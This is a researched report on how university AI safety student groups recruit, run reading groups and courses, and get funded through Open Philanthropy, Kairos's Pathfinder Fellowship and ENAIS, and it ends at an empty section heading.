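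Some groups seem to have copied Harvard's wording too. The 2022 post describes AI safety as having "open opportunities for many more researchers to make progress on it". The Harvard group, now called AISST, used the same words in a later description of itself, and they also appear on the Columbia AI Alignment Club's website.

Harvard's advice later reached organisers who had no contact with Harvard. Nikola Jurković, an organiser there, let the Centre for Effective Altruism adapt some of his articles for an online guide to running a group. Kairos' *AI Safety Groups Resource Center* also credits him for letting it adapt some of his articles. According to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, the resource centre has dozens of articles, which every Pathfinder fellow can use.

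Copying an existing plan saves a busy student a lot of time, but it can also discourage thought. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, a former leader of Oxford's group regrets reusing the previous year's plan on the assumption that smarter people had already worked it out, when few people had tried anything else. The organiser also suspects that it would have been easier to stay enthusiastic about a plan of their own, even if it had turned out much the same.

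### Stanford's four stages

Mukobi drew the Stanford plan as a tree, with students moving up from the soil to the branches. The four stages were a wide pool of possible recruits, a reading group to select among them, training for those who stayed, and a network of professionals for them to join.

The organisers would first use mailing lists, professors and other clubs to invite as many suitable students as they could to an introductory session within the first couple of weeks of term. The session would include free food and books, a talk of about 20 minutes, some discussion, and a form to sign before leaving. The form required little more than a name and email address, because Mukobi wanted joining to be as easy as possible at this point.

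The reading group served as a filter, and Mukobi was happy for students to leave if they discovered that they didn't want to work on AI safety, as he expected many would. The organisers only wanted to avoid losing people because they were bored, busy or felt out of place. They planned to group students with similar backgrounds, send reminders a day or two before each meeting, and have everyone add a question to a shared spreadsheet after finishing the reading, so the rest of the group could see who hadn't done it. People who already knew the arguments and wanted to work in the field could skip this stage.

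Those who finished, were still interested and seemed promising would become core members. From then on the organisers would try to keep everyone, by meeting core members individually, helping them choose courses and running the coworking sessions every week. Students would also start doing useful work at university, such as running experiments or writing clear summaries of other people's research. In the last stage they would move into jobs or summer programmes and, Mukobi hoped, come back as mentors and guests.

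Mukobi estimated that four part-time organisers could support 64 fellows and 20 core members, with half an hour a week for each core member. If a fifth of the fellows became core members, a slightly higher share than Georgia Tech later achieved, the group would gain about 13 a term. By the end of the second term it would have about 26 core members, six more than the organisers could see every week. They would then have to meet people less often, which Mukobi allowed for, or persuade some of the new members to become organisers.

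Harvard's founders admitted only people considering a career in alignment and advised other groups to do the same, even if that left them with about five members. Their approach needs far fewer organisers than Stanford's, but it depends on someone having already found the interested students, as earlier outreach had at Harvard. Stanford's approach finds students nobody would have thought to invite.

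### Harvard's longer meetings

The Harvard group's most widely copied idea was to replace homework with reading during meetings. At the group's first two-hour meetings, members spent about half the time silently reading a paper together, usually on printed copies, and then discussed it. The founders found that this made it easier for people to attend, since nobody could fall behind. It also made meetings easy to plan and meant that everyone in the discussion had read the paper.

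In autumn 2022 the organisers at Harvard and MIT applied the same method to the Cambridge course. They replaced its seven 90-minute meetings with ten two-hour meetings, and fellows did all the reading in the room. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that fellows understood the readings much better, possibly because they weren't rushing to finish them beforehand, and that discussions improved because the texts were fresh in their minds. The organisers saw no sign that the longer meetings tired people out, and thought that alternating between reading and talking helped. They planned to shorten the next version to nine weeks.

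Harvard's new version had more meetings than the original but probably took less of a student's time. Chen describes the original as 90 minutes of discussion plus two and a half hours of reading and exercises each week, or 28 hours over seven weeks, compared with 20 hours for Harvard's ten meetings. If fellows read for half of each meeting, as members had in the spring, they read for about ten hours in total, while the original set 17 and a half hours of preparation. A student who did all the preparation would therefore cover less at Harvard, but the method makes sense if most students wouldn't do it all.

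The evidence that reading in the room improved comprehension is the organisers' impression. They had also brought in experienced facilitators, provided food and replaced readings that didn't work well, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the reading format. More than half of the fellows still left. The organisers sometimes gave different sections different readings to see which worked better, and they could have run a proper test fairly easily by setting homework for some sections.

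Other groups adopted the format anyway. At the University of British Columbia, Lucy and Josh ran two-hour meetings with dinner, about an hour of silent reading and an hour of discussion. AI Safety UCI, the group at the University of California, Irvine, offers an eight-week programme with dinner and no compulsory reading outside the sessions. The MIT and Oxford groups have also kept reading as part of their meetings.

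Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative set reading in advance, but its fellows often didn't do it. In 2026 the group was considering lengthening sessions and moving the reading back into them, partly because other organisers had recommended it. At the University of Buenos Aires, however, an organiser found that most participants did the reading but almost none did the exercises. That group split participants up at the start of each session. Those who had finished the material went straight to open questions, and the rest got a short summary.

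### The guide from 13 groups

By 2024 there were enough groups for organisers to pool their experience. Late that year they published a guide, to which people from 13 groups contributed in three rounds.

In June, 13 current and prospective organisers from nine universities met online. They decided against writing a guide together because they worried that early opinions would influence later ones. They asked organisers at 11 universities to write about two pages each on their group's aims, structure, advertising and activities, including anything that had failed. Seven universities contributed. The compilers turned the main points into 21 claims, and in August about 15 organisers voted on them at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups. They then discussed eight, mostly the more controversial ones.

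| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows should do the readings during sessions | 9 | 2 |
| Introductory fellowships should be selective, for example accepting under half of applicants | 9 | 2 |
| Advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, including about how bad things look | 3.5 | 8 |
| Organisers should choose participants for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
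| Even introductory fellowships should include hands-on work, such as coding | 2.5 | 7 |
| Machine learning bootcamps demand too much of students to be worth running | 3.5 | 5 |
| Research projects are a good next step after an introductory course | 7 | 5 |
| Groups should not change the Cambridge course much | 6.5 | 6 |
| It is fine to hold socials or coworking jointly with the EA club | 3.5 | 9 |

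The half votes presumably came from people who partly agreed. Few claims drew a vote from everyone in the room.

The vote on advertising reverses some of the early advice. In 2022 Chen suggested leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity so that a group would appear more mainstream, and Harvard's founders deliberately said little about existential risk on their website. Two years later, almost every voter wanted groups to mention catastrophe openly. ChatGPT may have made the subject sound less eccentric by then. Eight voted against being fully truthful about how bad things look, which suggests that many organisers still didn't want to dwell on it. That claim combined honesty with gloom, so some of the eight may have objected only to the gloom.

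The UBC group's experience supports being open. Its founders took a broad approach, which drew mostly people interested in present-day risks. They now advise organisers who care mainly about catastrophe to start small, establish that focus, and expand later.

The organisers preferred to select applicants by a minimum standard of skill and motivation rather than a fixed acceptance rate. They also recommended an application that takes at least 15 minutes, even at groups that accept nearly everybody, because it puts off people who would soon drop out. Georgia Tech's later experience suggests caution about rejecting people. Its technical fellowship accepted 39% of applicants in autumn 2025 and 77% in spring 2026. The organisers there concluded that selection is unreliable and that they had turned away several excellent people in the autumn for lack of room. They now recommend running more fellowships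 if there are enough promising applicants.

The claim about talent used the example of someone very keen to learn but with no computing experience. Nine voters would not rule that person out of a technical fellowship, and everyone wanted to discuss the question further. However, some groups had begun requiring applicants to be in at least their third year and to have taken a machine learning course.

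More people voted against than for three positions that appear in the guide's headings. These headings advise organisers to select mainly for talent, praise hands-on content in introductory courses, and call advanced bootcamps a poor fit for student groups. The compilers marked all three as "uncertain", but the vote counts are in an appendix, so anyone who reads only the headings could easily think most voters agreed with them.

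### Why agreement says little about effectiveness

Nine of the 11 voters favoured reading in sessions, but the voters had little evidence beyond their own groups and what other organisers had told them. By 2024 organisers had been reading the same posts and meeting at the same workshops for two years, and several of the nine may have got the idea, directly or indirectly, from Harvard. If so, their votes are not nine independent findings. Collecting written accounts before the discussion could stop people from influencing one another that summer, but it couldn't undo earlier influence.

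The voters also all had groups that were still running and time to attend a workshop, so anyone whose group had collapsed after following the same advice was probably absent. The compilers had approached what they considered some of the world's top groups, which may do well because they are at famous universities with plenty of applicants. A group at Harvard can reject half its applicants and still fill every place, but the same policy might leave a group at a small college with only three participants.

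Practice didn't always match the votes, either. The compilers thought that a large share of groups, perhaps most, still set reading as homework. It would have been useful to check whether attendance held up better in groups that read together, but the guide gives no such figures. The compilers describe its recommendations as rough early guesses.

The poll is more useful for showing what organisers hadn't settled. They split almost evenly on whether to alter the Cambridge course, and 7 to 5 on research projects, so a new organiser can reasonably treat both as open questions and try something different.

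### Discussion groups and career clubs

Some critics doubted that a club should centre on a reading group. One, who had run marketing for Columbia's EA group, recalled that a handsome poster inviting students to talk about AI brought in applicants, but not talented machine learning students. The critic argued that ambitious people want to build careers and have little interest in philosophical discussions.

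The critic's example to follow was ML at Berkeley, a machine learning club with about 50 members who each worked 15 unpaid hours a week. It accepted about 7% of applicants. Members' projects often became published papers, and good students joined partly because other good students were there. An AI safety group like this would lead with projects and technical training and introduce the arguments about risk along the way.

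An organiser from Oxford, which already had a research programme of this kind, raised the main objection. Many machine learning students want research experience, so a group offering it on day one would attract people who don't care about safety and might then train them to make AI more powerful. Oxford therefore had students take the reading course before joining a project, so that they had at least shown some interest in the problem.

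The critic accepted this and suggested another filter. Students could take a demanding technical course before doing research, and organisers could see during it who cared about the risks. Inviting safety researchers to dinner and discussing the subject at socials might provide whatever further filtering was needed.

The University of Southern California (USC) tried something close to this in autumn 2022. Its organisers combined the Cambridge course with ML Safety Scholars, a course with coding projects and published papers on subjects such as anomaly detection. They attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds. An organiser there, commenting on the Harvard and MIT update, thought members had preferred the coding assignments to the discussions, but many still didn't believe that advanced AI threatened humanity. The organiser planned to add more discussion of that argument.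 Both sides could cite this result, since the projects attracted the students the critic wanted but many of them still doubted the reason for the group.

Adding projects to a reading group is not enough to turn it into a career club. UBC's founders offered their fellows an optional project during a mid-term break, and nobody did one. They then held a one-day project event, without mentors, in the week before exams, and two people came. Their successors plan to build a project into every course, with ideas prepared in advance.

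The career club model has also spread to policy. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* (2026) describes the AI Policy Accelerator at George Washington University. Its founder set it up inside the campus chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, which prepares students for careers in foreign policy. The chapter gave the group a mailing list, official recognition and some money. Students heard from organisations that place technical experts in government and toured the federal standards institute. A smaller group met weekly to write policy memos that a think tank might publish.

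Members of the Accelerator don't have to believe in existential risk, or even that artificial general intelligence is possible. Its founder worries about catastrophe but wanted to reach the many students who think only that AI is powerful and that government should understand it better. UBC's founders also took a broad approach, but they regretted it. The difference may be that the Accelerator teaches career skills that are useful whatever a member believes, whereas UBC's group depended on discussion and its members disagreed about what to discuss.

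The founder is less sure that the Accelerator will do much good, because a government career can take a decade to build and the founder suspects that superintelligence may be only two or three years away. The best reply is that forecasts may be wrong and that a few well-placed people sometimes matter. The founder cites as an example the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which failed in the Senate after a small network of activists opposed it.

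The strongest argument for a discussion community is that people seldom make major changes to their lives after hearing an argument once. Josh at UBC thinks it often takes months or years to absorb the case for AI risk. A community keeps students in touch with the subject for that long and gives them friends who take it seriously. If a club offers only career skills, students may leave for better-paid jobs as soon as they have those skills.

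### Recruiting without a community

Another critic, an EA organiser writing in 2022, thought AI safety didn't need student communities in either form. The critic supposed that fewer than 1% of members would ever get jobs in the field, and it is hard to sustain a club around a career that almost none of its members can have. Anthropic and Redwood Research had recently received about a hundred applications for each technical research post, but most applicants weren't qualified, so more enthusiasm on campus would bring in more applications without filling the posts.

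Clubs also spend much of their time on things that don't prepare anyone for a job. The critic wanted organisers to become recruiters who find promising students and send them to central courses, career advisers and workshops shared between universities. Expanding one good course usually takes less work than having dozens of students each build a worse one.

An organiser at Georgia Tech replied that the hundred-to-one figure was misleading because the advertisements listed few firm requirements, so they drew many people who would not have applied for an ordinary engineering post. The organiser added that general AI clubs thrive even though good AI jobs are hard to get, and that students take part more in in-person activities near where they live. The organiser agreed that anyone too busy to run a course should advertise the central one, perhaps with a weekly lunch for those taking it.

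The critic's estimate of under 1% now looks too low, at least for people who join a group's programmes. About 50 people joined UBC's programmes in the first year, and the founders know of about seven former participants who work in AI safety. Some of the seven might have entered the field anyway, and the field has grown since 2022. But if members have roughly a one-in-seven chance of entering the field, a club is much easier to sustain than the critic feared.

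Most groups have adopted half of the critic's proposal. They run the introductory course locally and send their best members to central research programmes. Chin and Rodskog also recruit founders directly, though their aim is still to start a community. Their AI Safety Seeding Initiative searches LinkedIn, Reddit and Discord for likely students, then interviews them for 20 minutes about their motives, knowledge, initiative and free time.

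Fears that AI would advance quickly gave the recruiters' side more support. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, which draws mostly on conversations at the next OASIS workshop in January 2025, assumes that human safety researchers will become largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote work. It therefore advises groups to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. It also recommends small gatherings over large events, more governance work, and selective training courses. It advises organisers who do useful research to protect their time, because many of the most valuable careers to come out of these groups have been the organisers' own.

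Readers disagreed about the graduate students. One pointed out that people with little experience had produced some of the best work in AI safety, and thought undergraduates would often be the better choice even over two years. Another regretted starting a college club and believed the time would have been better spent on research.

Georgia Tech's organisers also worried about time. In 2025 Yixiong and Parv planned to focus less on training new undergraduates, who would need at least two years to become useful to industry, and more on working with graduate students, who often only needed to redirect their research. An organiser at the University of Chicago answered that student groups have the most influence if advanced AI takes more than five years to arrive, so they might as well plan for that case. Chicago's group gives beginners their first research experience, which the organiser thought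 could help them enter the field about a year earlier.

Undergraduates made up 18 of the 58 people accepted for Georgia Tech's technical fellowship that autumn and 38 of the 68 accepted the following spring. Organisers had already reported in the 2024 guide that graduate students were hard to attract unless a group offered them a role as a mentor or leader.

### Methods that organisers kept and dropped

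Georgia Tech's clearest failure was a training scheme based on ARENA, a research engineering course. It began in March 2025, with students working through the material in groups, keeping one another on track and asking for help. Eight people had joined when Yixiong and Parv wrote about it that year, and most planned to become full-time safety researchers. A year later, about 40 people had taken part, but only two still worked with the group. Some of the others may have learned what they wanted and gone elsewhere, but the organisers decided that such a demanding course needs much closer supervision. They replaced it with two- to three-hour workshops on single topics.

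UBC did better with the same material. Fifteen students met for four hours every Thursday evening for seven weeks, with dinner provided and a PhD student to help them, and few dropped out. They covered only half of the first chapter, whereas groups elsewhere that met for eight hours a week typically got halfway through the second. The PhD student thought that a full day at the weekend would have worked better than an evening after lectures. The 2024 voters had also favoured a few long sessions over short weekly ones, by 6 to 2. Together, the poll and later experience suggest that an ARENA course works only if a group can provide long sessions and a capable teacher.

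All the voters agreed that good speakers improve a group's standing on campus, but they split 6 to 4 on whether talks help to recruit people at the start of term. The former Oxford leader came to think that talks weren't worth the effort, because the keenest members were just as happy to come to a social without a talk, and that two or three a term would have been enough to bring in newcomers. Georgia Tech has kept its talks but now wants speakers to explain why AI safety matters, because audiences struggled with detailed accounts of technical papers.

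Groups still hold socials, but organisers have become more selective about them. UBC's founders tried a fortnightly discussion group on topics that members suggested, but the six to nine people who came had such different views that conversation was difficult. The founders would now hold a social instead. They also found that newcomers feel lost at a party without some structure, such as an icebreaker. Georgia Tech's group held a mixer with another professional club that led to nothing useful, and has since moved away from socials without a specific purpose. It now proposes taking each reading group to a coffee shop between the second and third sessions, when people might otherwise start to stop coming.

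The former Oxford leader also tried to welcome philosophers, economists, engineers and computer scientists at once, and felt that the group served each of them only moderately well. Much of the strain came from planning backwards from an ideal result without asking what the organisers were good at. The leader enjoyed reading groups and research sprints but spent a good deal of the year on logistics, which they dreaded. The 2024 guide similarly advises groups to run a few things well.

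Individual meetings have lasted better than any other part of Stanford's plan. Georgia Tech's organisers call them probably the most neglected tool a group has, and also pair each new organiser with an experienced one for a short talk every week or two. They have kept less of Stanford's wide outreach, at least after the introductory course. They now look for a few exceptional people and give them most of their attention, because almost everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship had shown an early interest in AI safety.

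That pattern has two possible explanations. The organisers may be good at spotting people who will succeed, or people may succeed because organisers notice them early and give them introductions, projects and encouragement. Georgia Tech's organisers partly acknowledge the second explanation when they write that raising someone's ambitions is often a self-fulfilling prophecy. If that explanation is right, some of the quieter fellows they passed over might have done equally well with the same help.

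## Central support networks in grant and programme records

Most of the outside money for AI safety student groups seems to have come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. From 2022 it paid organisers directly and left most of the advice to others. In July 2025 it passed this work to Kairos, which it also funds and which now provides both money and mentors. A new group gets $500 to start with, while one grant for the Harvard and MIT groups came to $1.17 million.

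### The University Organizer Fellowship

Organisers who wanted pay had earlier applied to EA bodies. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran a programme for a small number of "focus" universities. After CEA closed it, organisers could still ask the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) to pay for their time. The fund then announced its own withdrawal in *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*, which left a new scheme at Open Philanthropy as the main place to apply. These bodies mostly supported EA chapters, but the change also affected AI safety courses because many of the early ones ran inside those chapters.

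Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy introduced the new scheme, the University Organizer Fellowship, in August 2022. They wanted to fund groups focused on a particular risk as well as EA groups, and mentioned the Harvard AI Safety Team as an exciting example. They thought that most people working on catastrophic risks had been drawn in by EA's philosophical arguments and so tended to recruit others the same way. They expected someone who came to the evidence about AI without that background to be more likely to take it directly to the students it concerned. Stanford's organisers had reached much the same conclusion that spring.

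By then Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated. Bergal looked above all for people who were open-minded and understood their subject. Bergal worried more about an ambitious organiser with a weak grasp of AI safety than about an unambitious one, because the ambitious one could mislead far more students about it. The standard was somewhat lower in places far from any existing activity, where a better organiser was unlikely to come along for several years.

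Under the fellowship's later terms, Open Philanthropy typically paid undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour in the US and £15 to £19 in the UK. Full-time organisers in the US started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, with up to 25% more if the work needed technical expertise. Groups could also claim expenses, commonly between $2,000 and $40,000 a year. Most grants went to individuals, largely students, who worked 15 hours a week or less.

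Zabel defended generous pay with a rough calculation. Zabel was fairly confident that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than middling. For someone working ten hours a week over 30 weeks, the raise costs an extra $4,500, which implies that Open Philanthropy valued a very strong group at least $90,000 more than a middling one. Nobody knew whether higher pay would have that effect, but Zabel called it an experiment worth trying for a few years.

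The fellowship didn't include mentoring. Bergal listed several other useful jobs that nobody was clearly responsible for, including writing guides for groups outside EA, holding events for organisers, sending experienced people to help new groups and finding students who might start a group. Kairos and its partners have since taken on or planned all of these.

### The end of undergraduate stipends

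Open Philanthropy's experiment with paying undergraduates lasted about two and a half years. *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) announced that the funder would accept no new applications for undergraduate stipends after 31 December. Graduate students and full-time staff could still apply.

Rose called the decision difficult. In the funder's surveys, organisers reported that stipends made them more motivated and effective and let them work more hours, and a few said they couldn't have organised without the money. But they also reported that other students often disapproved, mildly or moderately, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the stipends. Other kinds of student club rarely pay undergraduates. Rose thought organisers already had enough unusual ideas to explain without also having to justify being paid.

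For many groups, stipends probably cost more than food, rooms and publicity combined. At the old US rates, two undergraduates each working ten hours a week for 30 weeks would together have received between $12,600 and $16,200. In its 2025 terms, Open Philanthropy put the common range for a group's other expenses at $2,000 to $10,000 a year.

A commenter named Habryka objected that Open Philanthropy was choosing a less effective use of money to look frugal. Habryka said organisers would now have to explain why a club that believed in spending money well had stopped paying for useful work because others found it odd. David T answered that the surveys showed only that paid organisers did more, not that paying them was the best use of the money. Another commenter, Jason, suggested keeping stipends for students in financial need and capping them at normal campus wages, because organising often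 leads to paid work in the field and students with family money can more easily do it unpaid.

Jason's suggestion seems the best of these. A campus wage for students who would otherwise need another job is easy to defend, and it would have kept some of the organisers who couldn't work unpaid. But deciding who qualified would have taken staff time, and Rose was already trying to reduce the time Open Philanthropy spent on small grants.

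Most of this argument concerned EA clubs. In 2022 Bergal and Zabel expected pay to be less embarrassing at AI safety groups, because people associate AI with well-paid technology jobs and the groups don't claim to know the best way to spend money. The December 2024 rule applied equally to both kinds of group.

### The transfer to Kairos

When Open Philanthropy dropped undergraduate stipends, it also handed the funding of EA groups back to CEA, whose staff already advised those groups. It kept funding AI safety groups itself because it saw no clear candidate to take over.

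AI safety organisers could get advice from the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which began in CEA's groups team and moved to Kairos in 2024. Kairos matched each organiser with a paid mentor who had run a group. The pair spent three weeks on strategy and semester plans for the organiser's group, and Kairos had them write the plans in a shared document. Most pairs then continued until the semester ended. Until summer 2025, organisers normally applied to Open Philanthropy for money and to Kairos for a mentor.

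In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and passed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. It said that organisers did better with more active support than it had been able to give, and that it still valued the groups as highly as before. Kairos replaced both schemes with the Pathfinder Fellowship. According to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, admission standards would be broadly similar and groups would receive about as much as before.

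That autumn Kairos reported more than $1.4 million in grants to groups. This would average about $14,000 for each of the nearly 100 groups in its network, more than groups commonly requested under the old terms. A few large groups and some graduate stipends probably account for much of the total.

### How a group gets money through Pathfinder

Students applying to Pathfinder for autumn 2026 first fill in Kairos' form, *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, with basic information, written answers and a recording of themselves answering two short questions. Kairos expects this to take about an hour. Each organiser applies separately, and Kairos recommends that all of a group's main organisers apply. Applicants must have a strong interest in AI safety. Kairos co-director Topaz said in late 2025 that they must also know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner.

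Kairos decides on Pathfinder applications quickly, in most cases without an interview. Applications for autumn 2026 closed on 28 July, Kairos promised decisions by 3 August, and the programme began on 7 August. Pathfinder now takes more than 100 organisers a semester, so the successful applicants alone would have submitted over 200 recorded answers for staff to review in six days. But a fast decision lets organisers plan before the start of term, when most recruitment happens.

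Kairos pairs each fellow with a mentor, who holds regular calls with them and helps them plan the semester. Mentors normally need at least a year's experience of running a group, and some organisers have been mentors and fellows at the same time.

Each group starts with $500, enough for a launch event with pizza or the first few dinners of a small reading group. The fellow and mentor then draft a budget for the rest, which can include meals, rooms, speakers and computing. A group without its own legal entity receives this money through a nonprofit that acts as its fiscal sponsor. Official university club status doesn't make a group a legal entity, so most groups need a sponsor. In 2025 the sponsor was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

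Organisers spend the money with a card that has a fixed limit. Open Philanthropy used to send money to individuals, often as a lump sum, which complicated their taxes and made spending harder to track. With a card, students also don't have to pay first and wait to be reimbursed, as participants in Berkeley's first SPAR had to for their computing costs. By mid-2026 Kairos may have become the fiscal sponsor, since its job advert for a Head of Operations lists overseeing "our fiscal sponsorship of Pathfinder groups" as a duty. Groups that do have a legal entity get an ordinary grant.

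Some graduate students can also receive a stipend. When Pathfinder launched, Kairos was still working out how to pay them and thought BERI might hire them as contractors or employees.

Experienced organisers who don't need a mentor can apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant instead. The grant can cover a group's general budget or a single activity, such as a hackathon. On the spring 2026 form, Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, applicants state their goals, upload a one-semester budget and give the date by which they need the money. They also state how many graduate students will spend at least 15 hours a week on organising, excluding research, which suggests that Kairos reserves stipends for people who spend a lot of time organising.

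Kairos promised to process applications for these grants by 2 February if they arrived by 23 November. Many American semesters start in January, and Kairos gives "hard deadline Jan 15", in time for a club fair, as an example of a date an applicant might need. A group paid on 2 February could therefore miss the best weeks for recruitment. Kairos accepts applications all year, so a group can avoid this by applying earlier, but a leader who takes over in the autumn may not know to do so.

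Organisers quoted on the Pathfinder Fellowship's website praise the individual feedback most. João, at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil, believes the group there wouldn't exist without the programme. Kairos chose these comments to attract applicants, so they are weak evidence of the average fellow's experience, but João at least makes a specific claim that the support made a difference.

### The expansion of 2026

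In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. It had three employees in January and 12 by about September, and aimed to have 18 by the end of the year. The money also pays for SPAR, career workshops and several new projects. An advert for a head of its groups team lists $9.5 million over two years for university groups, which is 19% of the $50 million if it comes from the same grant.

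Spread evenly over 100 groups, $9.5 million would provide $47,500 a year for each. The groups are unlikely to receive that much directly, because Kairos also wants to pay regional organisers who each support several groups, run residencies where organisers learn from and help other groups, and start groups at leading universities that lack one. Harvard and MIT similarly have paid staff who support the student organisers, but one regional organiser would have to cover many more campuses.

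The new head of groups will decide which of these plans to pursue, which organisers to back and where the money goes. Kairos says in the advert that it already provides most of the support these groups receive. This appointment could therefore affect the average student group more than who becomes its next president.

### Large grants to Harvard, MIT and Berkeley

A few established groups have had far more money than a new group could expect. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $1,170,000 to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) for the running costs of the Harvard and MIT groups. The grant's date is unclear, but it must fall between spring 2023, when the Harvard group had not yet become AISST, and late 2025, when Open Philanthropy changed its name.

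CBAI received three other grants for related work: $550,000 for teaching and outreach to Harvard students, $387,741 for educational programmes that included support for both student groups, and $78,000, some time after December 2023, for a workshop for organisers from different universities. With the two earlier grants for offices and running costs, the total is about $2.95 million. That is more than twice what Kairos had given to all its groups by autumn 2025, though CBAI's grants cover a longer period.

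Berkeley also received $227,000 to support its student group, BASIS, according to the records of Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The grant probably came after spring 2023, since the organisers hadn't applied for funding when they ran their first SPAR that term.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New group in Pathfinder | $500, then an agreed budget | First expenses |
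| Typical group under Open Philanthropy's 2025 terms | $2,000 to $10,000 a year | Food, rooms, publicity |
| BASIS, through UC Berkeley | $227,000 | Education, research and policy |
| Harvard and MIT groups, through CBAI | $1,170,000 | Running costs |

The Berkeley grant would cover a $10,000 annual budget for more than 22 years. The results are harder to compare. The large grants can pay for staff and offices, which a typical budget can't. Open Philanthropy may have been right to back groups that had already shown they could recruit. But a successful group at a less famous university would have to find money for an office before it could show how it would use one.

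### Finding founders

Until 2026, central support mostly reached students who had already decided to run a group. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, tries to reach students before they make that decision. Its leaders, Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog, each founded a university group, and one of their two advisers works at Kairos.

They search online and ask people in AI safety to refer any promising student at a strong university without a group, even if the student seems unlikely to agree. They also want to hear from students who have no interest in AI safety, because these students may know someone suitable or be able to post a message where others on campus will see it. Tzu Kit Chan, the initiative's other adviser, had earlier given similar help to a founder of a group at Caltech.

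Candidates who do well in a short interview get help finding co-founders, building a website, planning the first semester and applying to Pathfinder. For especially promising groups, Chin and Rodskog may continue advising through the autumn or even do some of the organising themselves, with volunteers from other groups. This could solve the problem of a willing but overworked founder, but the group could also look active only until the outsiders leave, so its second year will be a better test than its first.

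Chin and Rodskog announced the initiative on 16 July, which left students who first heard of it then only 12 days to take the call, think about starting a club and apply to Pathfinder for autumn 2026. In 2025 Pathfinder also took applications in November. A similar second round would suit many founders better, although they would miss the main recruiting season.

Chin and Rodskog may well be right that these universities have capable founders who only need encouragement. But a student who needs persuading may also be less committed when the work becomes dull, and an interview can only partly guard against that. The initiative began too recently for anyone to know how many of its groups will last.

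### Shared administration in Europe

The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) began in 2023 as a group of volunteers. Its founders thought European researchers and local organisers were working in isolation from one another. They planned a database of people and groups, shared events, help for independent researchers with things like employment contracts, and closer contact with policymakers working on the EU's AI Act. They hoped to hire permanent staff but had no funding to do so, and ENAIS told anyone interested in a job there not to quit their current one yet.

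ENAIS's AI Safety Collab handles most of the administration of an introductory course for local groups. For the round described in *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, groups could sign up until 28 December with a form that took about 15 minutes. ENAIS then handled the applications, timetable and online systems, trained the facilitators and supplied publicity templates. All the groups used the same curriculum, Atlas Fundamentals in AI Safety. Participants had an orientation week and then four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten, ending on 1 March.

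Local organisers advertised the course, looked for facilitators and kept in touch with the keenest participants afterwards, and could also hold meetings in person. ENAIS estimated that the work would take two to ten hours a week before the course and no more than three once it began. One or two students could manage that alongside a degree, but a group that runs its own course has to do the rest of the work too.

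ENAIS reports that 54% of participants in recent rounds finished, but it doesn't define completion or give the number who enrolled. At Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022, about 46% of fellows were still attending near the end. In the Cambridge online course of 2021, about 71% attended at least three quarters of the discussions. ENAIS's five-week course should be easier to finish than either of those, so 54% is not especially impressive, but it is reasonable for a course that small groups can offer with little work.

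Participants rated the course 9.5 out of 10 on average. If only those who finished it gave ratings, the average excludes the people most likely to have disliked it. ENAIS also says that earlier rounds led to several new local groups. This is perhaps the more useful result in Europe, where a course can bring together people from different institutions before anyone has founded a group.

Someone who asked whether ENAIS would pay facilitators that winter was told it couldn't afford to. European groups can apply to Pathfinder, and some had earlier received money from Open Philanthropy, but ENAIS, which handled their shared administration, evidently had much less money than Kairos.

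### Dependence on one funder

Many new groups now get their money through several organisations that all depend on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It funds Kairos, which funds both the Seeding Initiative and the groups themselves. CEA, which took back the EA groups, had also been an Open Philanthropy grantee for years. The 2025 transfer brought groups closer to people who understand them but did little to give them a second source of money.

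Coefficient Giving also influences how Kairos works. In its announcement of the $50 million, Kairos thanked its funder for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans". Coefficient Giving has spent years studying student groups, so its advice may well be good. But if the funder's view of the field is wrong, Kairos is less likely to correct the mistake than an organisation with several large donors would be.

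The decision to end undergraduate stipends is the clearest example of the groups' dependence on one large funder. Rose acknowledged that the case was close and that other funders might see it differently. But no other funder was of similar size, so the decision changed the terms for undergraduate organisers at AI safety groups everywhere.

When Kairos started in 2024, its staff worried that AI might advance too fast for students to contribute in time. They estimated that their most promising participants would need one to three years before they could do useful work, and considered moving much of their effort away from university groups. If they had done so, most groups could have lost their main source of help. Kairos has since reduced the estimate to five to nine months and decided to do more for university groups. The new estimate applies only to roughly the top 30% of Pathfinder fellows,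 a group Kairos admits is hard to define precisely. Part of the reduction comes from people taking bigger risks, such as leaving university early.

In 2022 Bergal and Zabel argued against a single organisation being in charge. They did not plan to cover all student groups themselves, and thought several strong organisations would make the field more robust, bring in different views and create healthy competition. They also warned that bad advice to organisers could do harm. Three years later one nonprofit was providing most groups with money and advice.

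The shortage of people who can assess grants may explain this better than any preference for central control. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, describes dozens of donors who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years but rely on very few advisers. Student groups are especially awkward for a large donor to fund because each needs little money, but someone still has to judge the character of a 20-year-old organiser. Having more donors would not make the groups much more independent if those donors all relied on the same advisers.

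#### Common mentors and common methods

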